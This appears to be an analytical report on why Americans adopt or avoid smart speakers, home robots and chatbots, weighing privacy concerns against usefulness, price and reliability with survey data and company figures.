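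Smart speaker ownership can grow beyond a third of the population, as it has in the UK. In 2021, 25% of people aged 16 and over owned one in the UK, compared with 33% in the United States. By 2025 the figures were 45% and 35%, according to Edison Research's *UK Smart Speaker Ownership Outpaces U.S* (2025). Edison Research's *Top 10 Findings of 2025* (2025) reports ownership of 40% in Australia and 22% in New Zealand, though the age ranges differ a little. The speakers have the same microphones in all four countries, so if privacy concerns were what kept American ownership near a third, Americans would have to mind the microphones more than the British do, or get less from the speakers in return.

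### How a smart speaker records speech

A smart speaker's microphones are on all the time. A small program on the device compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and keeps overwriting the older sound. When the program finds a match, the speaker starts recording and sends the speech that follows to the company's servers. Software there turns the speech into text, works out the request and sends back an answer or a command, such as one to switch on a lamp. The company may keep the recording.

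If the speaker works as intended, conversation without the wake word never leaves the house. But the program only estimates the likelihood that someone said the word, so a similar-sounding name on television can activate the speaker. Owners also have to trust the company's description of the system, since few of them could check it.

These are the main incidents that have tested that trust:

- A faulty button on an early Google speaker switched on recording when nobody had asked for it. Google disabled the button on all of the devices with a software update, as Statista describes.
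- In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed people around the world to listen to and transcribe a sample of Alexa recordings in order to improve the software. Many owners had assumed that only machines heard them.
- In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties, as Harding notes in *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* (2025). The US government had accused it of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, even when parents asked for their deletion.
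- On March 28, 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo owners have their requests processed on the device. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) quotes Amazon's explanation, which was that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers.

The 2025 change affected fewer people than the headlines suggested, because only three Echo models had offered the setting. Amazon moved their owners to another setting that deletes each recording after Alexa handles the request, The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* notes that even the old setting sent some audio to Amazon, for instance during calls. But owners who refuse to let Amazon save their recordings now lose the features that depend on recognizing who is speaking, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will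 be sent to Amazon* (2025).

None of these incidents produced a visible drop in ownership, which rose by 10 points in the two years after the news about human listeners. That is weak evidence that people did not care, because the pandemic kept them at home for much of that time and ownership might have grown faster without the news. Ownership also may not fall soon after people get angry, since someone who unplugs an Echo still owns it.

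### Privacy worries among owners and non-owners

If privacy worries kept people from buying, non-owners should be more worried than owners. In the 2019 survey by NPR and Edison Research, the two groups gave similar answers:

| | Owners who agree | Non-owners who call it a reason not to own one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackers could use it to reach my home or data | 58% | 57% |
| It bothers me that it is always listening | 51% | 58% |
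| The government could listen in | 49% | 38% |

However, the two columns come from different questions. Owners only had to agree that they worried, while non-owners had to say that the worry was a reason for not buying. Some non-owners probably worry without counting it as a reason, so the gap between the groups may be wider than the table suggests. The table still shows that about half of owners had the same worries and bought a speaker anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox.

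Lack of need was about as common a reason as privacy. In the same survey, 60% of non-owners agreed that they did not need that type of technology. People could give several reasons, so these percentages overlap, and the share of non-owners who were bothered by the listening but did not cite lack of need could be anything from zero to 40%. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) reports interviews from the same period with 17 users and 17 non-users. Many of the non-users either saw no use for smart speakers or did not trust the companies that made them.

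Non-owners who wanted a speaker are more informative, because something other than lack of interest stopped them from buying one. They made up 20% of non-owners in 2019. Among them, 63% cited hackers as a reason for not buying, up from 41% in 2017, and 55% cited the device's constant listening, up from 36%. Price came third, at 53%.

Judging by later ownership figures, many of these people probably bought a speaker eventually. At the time of the survey, about 21% of adults owned one, and a fifth of the other 79% were interested. Together, these groups made up about 37% of adults, which is close to where ownership leveled off. If everyone who was interested but worried about hackers had stayed away, ownership would have stalled at about 27%, but it passed that level by 2021. This calculation assumes that most later buyers had said they were interested, which nobody checked.

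Owners' answers over time also suggest that worried people did not stay out of the market. Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) reports that 47% of owners in 2022 said it bothered them that their device was always listening, up from 38% in 2017. If worried people had stayed out, owners would have become more relaxed over time. Some owners may also have become worried after they bought.

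Many people without a smart speaker talk to an assistant on another device. In 2019, 54% of smartphone owners who had no smart speaker used their phone's voice assistant at least sometimes. By 2022, 62% of American adults used a voice assistant on some device, according to NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report* (2022), while only about 35% of Americans owned a smart speaker. So at least a quarter of adults used voice assistants without owning a smart speaker. The simpler explanation is that their phones already do what they need, though they may also find a microphone in the kitchen more troubling than one in a pocket.

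Other kinds of reluctance may matter too. Morris (2018) cites a survey in which 72% of owners used voice assistants in front of other people, while only 29% of non-owners were comfortable doing so. Some people apparently feel silly talking to a machine. *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a survey of 1,007 Western Europeans in which people feared that smart products would make them lose control over their lives as well as their data.

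### What owners do with them

Owners have accepted the microphone, so their use of the speaker is a fairly good test of its usefulness. In 2019, the most common requests in a given week were for music (77% of owners), the weather (75%) and answers to general questions (74%). Timers and the time of day followed, at 53% each. A phone can do all of these things, though less conveniently for someone with wet hands. Only 27% had used the speaker to control another household device that week.

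People who had owned a speaker for longer used it for fewer things. Those who had owned one for three months or less used an average of 11.7 functions in the past week, compared with 7.0 for those who had owned one for at least two years. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so differences between early and recent buyers may explain the gap. But the survey probably understates how much use declines, because its averages exclude people who had got rid of their speakers.

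Regular use seems to have fallen since 2019, when 69% of owners used their speaker daily. RAB's *Smart Speakers*, from the American radio industry's trade body, gives 50% daily and 24% rarely or never for 2023, though the two surveys may not be comparable. In January 2025, 18% of Americans had listened to audio on a smart speaker in the past week, about half the share who owned one. Podcasts suit a loudspeaker well, but the share of weekly podcast listeners who play them on smart speakers fell from 31% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Barrett Media's *How YouTube Propelled Smart TVs Past Smart Speakers* (2025) attributes this fall mainly to YouTube on television.

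**Shopping by voice.** Amazon had hoped people would use their speakers to shop, but shopping was not among the ten most common weekly requests in 2019. In the survey that Morris cites, 17% used voice services to order takeout or food delivery. Products are hard to compare by ear, and some owners may not trust an assistant with their money, so limited usefulness and reluctance could both explain why more people don't shop by voice.

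The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindle e-readers and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Owners may still have found Alexa useful, because setting a kitchen timer by voice is handy but earns Amazon nothing after the sale.

Recent figures for "Alexa for Shopping" are weak evidence about smart speaker use, because the product is the assistant in Amazon's store. Amazon called it Rufus until May, according to Retail Dive (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that more than 400 million customers used it in the year to October 2026.

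### Alexa+: a better assistant with the same microphone

Amazon has since replaced the software inside its speakers, which makes it possible to test the two explanations. Alexa+ uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so it can hold a conversation and carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. It became available to all US customers in February 2026, free with a Prime subscription and $19.99 a month without one (Amazon, 2026). The speakers still have microphones, and owners can no longer choose to have requests processed on the device. If Alexa's limits were the main problem, owners should now use their speakers more and other people should start buying them. Most non-owners should still stay away if the problem was the microphone.

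Amazon's own figures show a large increase in use. Its head of Alexa spoke of "tens of millions" of Alexa+ customers in January 2026 (Tom's Guide, *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI*, 2026). Amazon then said that customers interacted with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old version. It told Modern Retail (2026) that they used it for recipes five times as much, and *Amazon Reports Alexa+ Drives 3x More Purchases Than Original Alexa* (gentic.news, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that they made three times as many purchases. Amazon gave no starting level for purchases, so the number may still be small. The first users had asked for early access, so they were probably keener than most.

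In October 2026 Amazon said that hundreds of millions of people were using "the new Alexa experiences" and were talking to Alexa two to three times more. That total must include many people other than American smart speaker owners, because Edison estimates that 112 million Americans aged 12 and over own a smart speaker. Still, if use among owners has at least doubled, the old assistant's limits had been keeping them from using it more.

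There is no sign yet of a rush of new buyers. In May 2026, TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecast that worldwide shipments would fall by 6% over the year. TechInsights had earlier expected modest growth. The report attributed the expected fall to squeezed household budgets, a lack of new hardware, owners keeping their speakers for longer, and competition from voice assistants on phones, tablets and TVs, but did not list privacy as a cause. Edison conducted the interviews behind its 39% figure the month before the general release, so that figure cannot show the release's effect.

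Complaints about Alexa+ are often about reliability. One German reviewer went back to the old version after a week (mobiFlip, *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, 2026). The new assistant was slow to switch on the lights, mixed up the rooms, and tried to turn up the heating when he asked it to set a lamp's brightness. For someone who mainly wants to switch lights on and off by voice, a more capable assistant can be a worse product. In Ofcom's *Smart speakers research*, a set of interviews by the UK communications regulator, users' most common complaint about earlier assistants was that speakers ignored commands or did the wrong thing.

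Privacy is among the reasons people give for abandoning their speakers. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists it with intrusive advertisements and erratic performance. *3 Reasons To Ditch Your Amazon Alexa Device* (Oliveto, 2026) also names security and advertisements. Neither gives figures for how many people give up their speakers for each reason.

Limited usefulness explains why American ownership levelled off better than privacy worries do. About half of owners shared the main privacy worries but bought a speaker anyway, most owners used theirs for a few simple tasks, and millions of non-owners already had a voice assistant on their phone. Privacy worries probably delayed some purchases and prevented others, but the surveys are too crude to estimate how many.

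Sales of Amazon's newest products could measure reluctance more directly. Amazon sells the Echo Studio speaker for $219.99, or for $249.99 with a camera that lets Alexa see the room, and it advertises its new bedside clock as camera-free. If Amazon published sales of the two Echo Studios, they would show how many buyers will pay $30 more for a camera in the house, but they wouldn't cover people who bought neither.

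## Home robots: sales, prices and willingness to buy

Living with a home robot takes more trust than living with a smart speaker, because the robot moves around the house, usually with a camera. Robot vacuum cleaners are the only home robots that have sold in large numbers. Several companies now offer robots with arms for about $8,000 to $20,000, but almost no household has one yet. Evidence of demand for them comes mostly from preorders and surveys.

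### Robot vacuum cleaners

iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. Even if each of the 14 million it had sold by 2016 had gone to a different American home and still worked, only about 11% of homes would have had one, and iRobot sold many abroad. By May 2025, ownership of robot vacuums of any brand had reached only 15%. Smart speakers passed that share within four years of their launch, while robot vacuums took more than a decade.

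Price does not explain this well. A basic robot vacuum has never cost much more than a few days' average pay, whereas refrigerators cost British workers weeks of wages in the 1950s.

Limited usefulness explains more of the reluctance to buy home robots. In 2018, Gizmodo's *Survey* described robot vacuums as tending to "choke to death" when they met an obstacle. Many later models use a camera to recognise and avoid cables, socks and pet mess, but most still cannot climb stairs or clean a cluttered floor.

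Cameras made robot vacuums more useful but also created a privacy risk. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. iRobot had sent the pictures to a contractor to be labelled for training image-recognition software, and some of the contractor's workers shared them online. iRobot replied that the pictures came from development models it did not sell, and that the testers had agreed to send it data. Ownership polls are too few and too different from each other to show whether the news put buyers off.

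iRobot entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in December 2025, as Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes. Sacra treats this as a sign that the whole category is fragile. But iRobot had been losing customers to Chinese rivals such as Roborock, whose own sales were growing. The bankruptcy is good evidence that an early lead in home robots does not guarantee a profit. It is weak evidence about demand, because a household that buys a Roborock instead of a Roomba still has a robot vacuum.

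### Robots with arms

The best-known humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot for the home is NEO. Its maker, 1X, opened preorders on October 28, 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's announcement, gave a price of $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery. Renters must commit to six months, so trying one costs at least about $3,000.

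1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers reserved 10,000 NEO robots in five days, which was the company's entire planned production for the following year. The number who pay the full price will be a better measure of demand, because a reservation is a small commitment. *Media Monitor* (2026), a roundup of robotics news, reports that a rival is taking refundable $200 deposits on the same terms as 1X. On those terms, the 10,000 customers have put down about $2 million in refundable deposits for robots that would cost them $200 million.

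Deliveries have lagged far behind reservations. In April 2026, 1X told customers that some would get their NEO robot that year and others later, and that its own staff had priority for the robots being built at the time. In early November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". The only users it mentioned were employees, some of whom had taken home the head of a defective robot and were using it to control their televisions. Neither source mentions a paying customer with a NEO at home.

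Other companies are trying simpler machines. Weave Robotics sells a robot with wheels and no fingers that folds laundry and tidies up (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). Sunday, another startup, planned to place its wheeled robot with fifty households in a trial starting in late 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

| Robot and maker | Price | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NEO (1X) | $20,000, or $499 a month | First deliveries promised for 2026 |
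| Isaac 1 (Weave Robotics) | $7,999 | Launched in July 2026 |
| Memo (Sunday) | Under $10,000 (target) | Trial in 50 homes planned |
| Voxel (Tuesday Labs) | $20,000 (projected) | Deliveries in 2028 or later |

The total number of humanoid robots installed is a very poor measure of household adoption. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites him as adding that only a few thousand were actually working, and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. These figures are one executive's estimates.

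Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will not reach homes soon either. Tesla has started early production on a line designed to make a million robots a year, and expects to deliver the first ones to other companies for industrial jobs around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Even NEO is partly an industrial product. Robots in Life reports that 1X has agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, the same number that households reserved in the first five days.

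### What NEO does alone, and when a person takes over

At launch, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. It also advertised that NEO could fold laundry, organize shelves and tidy. For any chore NEO cannot do on its own, the owner books a session with a "1X Expert", who guides it by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely while seeing through its cameras.

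Home robots need a human operator for a wide range of chores. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that a task lasting more than about 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. 1X's chief executive admitted that operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) points out that NEO did nothing autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it before the launch. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to the account quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, so better AI alone would not have fixed the slow folding.

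During a session, a 1X employee in California sees and hears through the robot. Owners choose when sessions happen. They can also mark rooms the robot must not enter and have it blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. 1X says it does not sell the data it collects or build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The opt-out is hard to reconcile with the chief executive's statement that 1X would ask early buyers to agree to let operators look into their homes. Perhaps owners can keep their recordings out of training but still need an operator for difficult chores.

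NEO's privacy risk is different from a smart speaker's because its operator watches live and can pick up objects through the robot, whereas Amazon's staff listened to a sample of recordings afterwards. TechRadar mentions worries on Reddit that someone could use the robot to ransack a house. Owners who don't want a stranger looking in can decline the operator sessions, but according to the launch description, their $20,000 would then buy help only with doors, lights and fetching things.

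So a refusal on privacy grounds is partly a judgement of the robot's performance. Someone who turns NEO down because of the operator might buy a robot that worked alone. Sunday may test this. According to Sacra, it trains its robot beforehand on data from people wearing special gloves and doesn't use teleoperation in the home.

### Four surveys with very different answers

Surveys of Americans have found anything from 11% to 65% in favour of a household robot:

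| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings, 2018 | 2,021 adult internet users | Interest in a cleaning robot | 20% |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 1,247 adults | Interest in a robot to help with household tasks | 38% |
| Verasight, August 2025 | 1,000 adults | Likelihood of buying "a robot assistant like Optimus" | 11% |
| Altman Solon, November 2025 | Over 1,000 consumers | Interest in owning an advanced home robot | 65% |

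Brookings is a think tank, and its results here come from Gizmodo. YouGov and Verasight are polling companies that published their own surveys. Altman Solon is a consultancy that advises telecoms, media and technology companies, some of which might welcome evidence that people want robots. That could have affected how it framed its questions, but the differences between the surveys' results can be explained without it.

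The highest headline figure measures interest in owning a home robot, while the lowest measures likelihood of buying one. In Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), 65% were interested in owning a robot, but only about 5% would pay $10,000 or more for one. In Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely*, 73% said they were unlikely to buy, including 50% who chose "extremely unlikely", while 16% were neutral and 11% were likely to buy. The 60-point drop within Altman Solon's sample is larger than the 54-point gap between its 65% and Verasight's 11%. The 5% is also close to the 6% in Verasight's survey who were "very" or "extremely" likely to buy, although Verasight did not mention a price.

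Naming Optimus in the survey may also have lowered Verasight's figure. Altman Solon found that people tended to either love or hate Optimus's design and that softer-looking robots scored better overall. Some of Verasight's respondents may also have been giving their opinion of Tesla or Elon Musk.

YouGov found 38% interested and Altman Solon 65%. The word "advanced" may have made people think of a more capable machine, and the answer options may have differed. Neither price nor the difference between interest and buying explains the gap. The rise from 20% in 2018 to 38% in 2025 doesn't prove that Americans have become more interested in robots, because a "cleaning robot" is a narrower product than one that helps with household tasks.

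Brookings also asked about other jobs. Only 17% were interested in a robot guard and 9% in one to care for a child or an ageing relative, so people who refuse a robot for one job may still accept one for another. Much of the lack of interest did not come from fear. 68% were uninterested in a cleaning robot and 61% were not worried about robots in the long run, so at least 29% were both uninterested and unworried.

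Differences by age are a better hint of reluctance. In YouGov's survey, 52% of adults under 35 were interested, compared with 26% of those aged 55 and over. Lower incomes cannot easily explain this gap, since the question was about interest, not paying. Older people might also gain more from a machine that bends and lifts, although many live in smaller households with less to clean.

### A rough demand curve

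The two surveys that asked about price provide enough data to draw a rough demand curve, which shows the share of people who would buy at each price, but both surveys leave gaps.

In YouGov's survey, 32% of respondents would spend less than $500 on a household robot, 20% would spend $501 to $1,000, and 24% would spend $1,001 to $5,000. The remaining 24% may have been willing to pay more, unwilling to pay anything, or unsure. Altman Solon found that 69% would not pay more than $5,000 and that 25% would not buy at any price. It is unclear whether the 69% includes the 25%. Read literally, it should, because people who would not buy at any price would not pay more than $5,000 either. In that case, 31% would pay more than $5,000. If Altman Solon counted the two groups separately, only 6% would.

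| Price | Would pay it (YouGov) | Would pay it (Altman Solon) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any price | – | 75% |
| Over $500 | 44–68% | – |
| Over $1,000 | 24–48% | – |
| Over $5,000 | 24% at most | 6% or 31% |
| $10,000 or more | – | about 5% |

The ranges in the YouGov column depend on how the missing 24% would have answered. The lower Altman Solon figure for $5,000 is more believable, because 31% would exceed the maximum possible under YouGov's results. The separate count is also consistent, since 69%, 25% and about 5% add up to about 99%.

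Whichever reading is right, about 25% of people would refuse a robot at any price, on principle or for some other reason. About 5% would buy one at $10,000, and the remaining 70% or so would buy only at a lower price. The people priced out therefore outnumber the refusers by almost three to one. NEO costs twice the $10,000 price, so an even smaller share should be willing to buy it. At Isaac 1's price of $7,999, between 5% and 31% would buy.

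The curve is less reliable at low prices. At least 76% of YouGov's respondents named an amount they would spend, but only 38% were interested in having a robot. So at least half of those who named an amount were not interested, and some of them may have chosen "less than $500" to mean they would spend nothing. The share who would not buy a robot at any price could therefore be well above 25%.

Willingness to spend rises with income, as expected if price matters. Among people earning under $40,000, 14% would spend $1,001 to $5,000, compared with 38% of those earning over $80,000. When YouGov asked about concerns, cost came first at 60%, followed by reliability at 49%, privacy at 48% and the family's safety at 43%, while 33% worried about space. People could evidently choose several concerns, so we can't tell from these figures how many would buy a robot if one concern were removed. The 25%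 who would not buy one at any price must include some whose reason is not reluctance, because they expect the robot to break or have nowhere to put it.

In Altman Solon's survey, just over half of respondents expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. If NEO saves six hours a week, renting it works out at about $19 an hour, more than that 61% would pay. Buying one for $20,000 works out at about $13 an hour if it lasts five years and needs no repairs.

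These answers are hard to reconcile with the $5,000 limit. Six hours a week at $14 an hour is worth about $4,400 a year, or nearly $22,000 over five years. Someone who believed both figures and expected the robot to last that long should be willing to pay NEO's full price. Perhaps most people had not done this calculation. They may also doubt that the robot would last or save that much time. If so, part of their apparent resistance to the price is doubt about performance.

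### Reliability and supply come first

Such doubt is reasonable at present. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56% of their attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole job. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, so the technology is improving quickly. But a robot given three chores a day would still leave about 40 unfinished or botched every month.

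Success rates are much higher for single chores. Sunday reported 99% for folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026). At that rate the same household would have about one failure a month. The severity of each failure matters too, since a crushed wine glass is dangerous while a badly folded towel is only a nuisance. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but considers the robot still short of the reliable autonomy that everyday chores need.

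Durability is a separate problem. Lambert reports that Tesla is still working to keep Optimus from wearing out after a month of use. A $20,000 robot that lasted one year and saved six hours a week would cost about $64 for each hour saved.

Teleoperation can hide a robot's unreliability from the customer, but someone has to pay the operator. If an operator earned $20 an hour, 25 hours of work a month would use up NEO's whole rental fee. People who expect a robot to save them six hours a week are counting on about that much work. A company could afford to pay operators to help a robot that fails occasionally, but not one that needs help with most of its work.

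Supply is even tighter. If the share of consumers who would pay $10,000 or more applies to households, about 5% of American households, or 6.5 million, would pay that much. 1X can initially build 10,000 robots a year and hopes to reach a rate of 100,000 by the end of 2027. Even at the higher rate, it would need 65 years to supply all these households. Many would surely back out when asked for the money, but even if nine in ten did, 1X would still have more than six years of orders at that rate. For the next few years, the number of humanoids in homes will depend mainly on how many robots companies can build and how well the robots work. During that period, neither low ownership nor fast growth from almost zero will be evidence of whether consumers are reluctant.

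Robot vacuums roughly suggest what might happen once home robots are cheap, plentiful and able to work alone. Cleaning floors was the most popular task in YouGov's January 2025 survey, chosen by 93%, presumably of those interested in a household robot, which would be about 35% of all adults. Four months later, only 15% had a robot vacuum, although they had been on sale for over twenty years and needed no operator.

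## Chatbots: rapid uptake by people who distrust AI

Chatbots face few of the obstacles that hold back home robots. The best-known ones have free versions, run on phones and computers people already own, and require no delivery. Chatbot use has grown quickly, even among people who expect AI to do harm, which suggests that refusing AI on principle is not widespread.

### Generative AI use since 2024

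The best record of this growth is a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The table also includes the same economists' three companion series, published in 2026, on any use outside work, use outside work in the past week, and use for work.

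| | Q3 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any use | 44.6% | 51.9% | 61.8% |
| Any use outside work | 36.0% | 45.9% | 54.8% |
| Use outside work in the past week | 28.7% | 38.3% | 47.9% |
| Any use for work (employed people only) | 33.3% | 35.1% | 45.2% |

The share of people who use chatbots at all has risen by about 10 percentage points a year and shows no sign of leveling off. Smart speaker ownership also rose quickly before it stalled, so the growth so far isn't enough to predict how high chatbot use will go.

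People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most, but Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by post and interviews some members by telephone, gets a similar result. Its figure of 49% for chatbot use in February 2026 is lower mainly because it includes people aged 65 and over, of whom only 23% use chatbots. Without them it would be about 57%, close to the 57.9% that Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter.

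SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found much higher use, with 65% of all US adults having used an AI platform in a single week of May 2026. Three months of growth cannot explain a gap that large. Perhaps some people counted the AI answers inside a search engine or a messaging app.

### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compare generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting the years since each technology's first mass-market product. The starting dates, which they chose partly by asking ChatGPT, are August 1981, when IBM released its first personal computer; April 1995, when the internet opened to commercial traffic; and November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

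Generative AI was used by 39.6% of Americans in year two, a figure the published version of the paper (2026) revised to 45%. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level and personal computers about 12, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research. Use of personal computers rose from 20% in year three to 70% in year 22, and use of the internet rose from 20% in year two to 60% in year seven.

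Most of generative AI's lead over the computer in adoption comes from use outside work. In the 2024 paper, 34% of people used generative AI outside work after two years, while 5% used a computer at home after three. At work, the figures were 27% and 25%. The published version also puts generative AI ahead at work, but by less than overall.

The faster uptake of ChatGPT does not show that people value AI more than they valued computers. As Bick and colleagues point out, a family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, whereas ChatGPT is free. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 also already lived in a home with the internet access needed to use it. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 must have expected a lot from it, while someone typing a question into ChatGPT only needs to expect an answer worth a minute's effort.

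Part of this objection does not apply to the comparison at work, because office workers did not usually pay for the computers on their desks. AI's lead is also smallest in that comparison.

Reluctance is easier to measure with a free product than an expensive one, because price keeps fewer people from using it. In Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, only 3% of non-users gave cost as a reason for not using AI. The 38% of working-age adults who did not use generative AI in spring 2026 are therefore a rough upper limit on refusal in that age group. The true figure is probably well below that, because some of them have no use for AI and the share of non-users has been falling by 10 percentage points a year.

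### Regular use, and whether people are cutting back

Most of these figures count someone who used a chatbot only once last month as a user. Pew Research Center found that 16% of all US adults use chatbots several times a day or more, 8% about once a day, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. So about half of users use them daily, and almost a third use them less than several times a week.

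Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) gives a lower figure for daily use, about a quarter of users, although nearly 90% use generative AI every week. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In their 2024 surveys, Bick and colleagues counted people as daily users only if they had used generative AI every day of the previous week, but someone who missed a day could still answer "about once a day" in Pew's survey.

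Some evidence suggests that people are cutting back. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks three surveys of AI use for work. Use has fallen in the survey by Hartley and colleagues, but is still rising towards 50% in those by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues. Executives in most of the countries the lab covers also forecast lower adoption of generative AI by firms, but this is weak evidence about household use.

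People who use generative AI outside work seem to be using it more regularly. The share who had used it in the past week rose from 80% in the third quarter of 2024 to 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. If many users were losing interest, this share should have fallen as they switched from weekly to occasional use.

However, someone who gives up completely drops out of both figures, and the totals show only how many more people started than stopped. If one user in twenty gave up each quarter, that would be about 3% of working-age adults, but the total would still rise as long as more people joined. Counting those who quit would require a survey that followed the same people over time. The available figures rule out a general decline in use, but some people may still be steadily quitting because they tried AI and disliked it.

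### A study of household web browsing

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, rather than relying on people to report their own AI use, which they may misremember or prefer not to admit. The households had let Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, install tracking software on their home computers in exchange for free software and similar rewards. The records show which sites each household visited, when and for how long.

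By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had visited ChatGPT at least once, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. These figures are low partly because the study covers only ChatGPT's website on home computers, not phones, other chatbots or AI features inside other software. In surveys from the same months, over a third of working-age adults said they used generative AI outside work.

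| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged head of household | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Old head of household | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening "generative AI divide". The gap in ChatGPT use between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, but it shrank in proportion, with high-income households going from 69% to 53% more likely to have used ChatGPT. Percentage-point gaps nearly always widen early in an adoption S-curve, even when the slower group will eventually catch up. The age gap is more worrying, because it grew in points and did not shrink in proportion. Some of the age gap may reflect devices, if older people use home computers and phones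 differently from younger people.

In the study, households were more likely to have used ChatGPT if a chatbot could help with more of what they already did online. The researchers calculated what share of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose main activities a chatbot could mostly do or help with, such as Wikipedia and homework sites. Among the third of households with the highest share, 20% had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 12% among the third with the lowest.

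Part of that difference remains among households of the same income and age in the same city. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. So some people stay away because they have less to gain, and a survey of attitudes could easily misclassify them as reluctant. But the effect is modest and leaves plenty of room for other causes. The study did not measure trust, and people who read a lot of Wikipedia may also be more curious about new software.

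Blank and colleagues also estimate how ChatGPT changed what people did at home. They compare households whose 2021 browsing made them more or less likely to adopt it, and conclude that adopters spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones. From this they infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76–176% more efficient. But they estimate that leisure browsing rose about 4.5-fold, which is hard to believe of a typical user when ChatGPT took up 0.40% of browsing time. A student who finished school after 2021 might also have switched from homework sites to games for reasons unrelated to AI, though the study controls for the broad mix of sites each household visited.

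### Whether trust explains who uses chatbots

Young adults use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic about AI. The table shows answers to Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, which asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect AI to be bad for them personally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
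| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 28% |

Older people are less sure about AI, which explains part of the age difference in attitudes. Among those who gave an opinion, the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8, with 52% of adults under 30 and 44% of those over 65 expecting AI to be bad for society. Verasight also found the most anxiety among the young, with 28% of adults under 30 strongly agreeing that the rise of AI makes them anxious, compared with 22% of all adults.

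Many people evidently use AI despite distrusting it. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots, so at least 20% did both. By the same calculation, at least 14% of adults under 30 used chatbots and expected AI to be bad for society. The true overlap is probably much larger in both cases.

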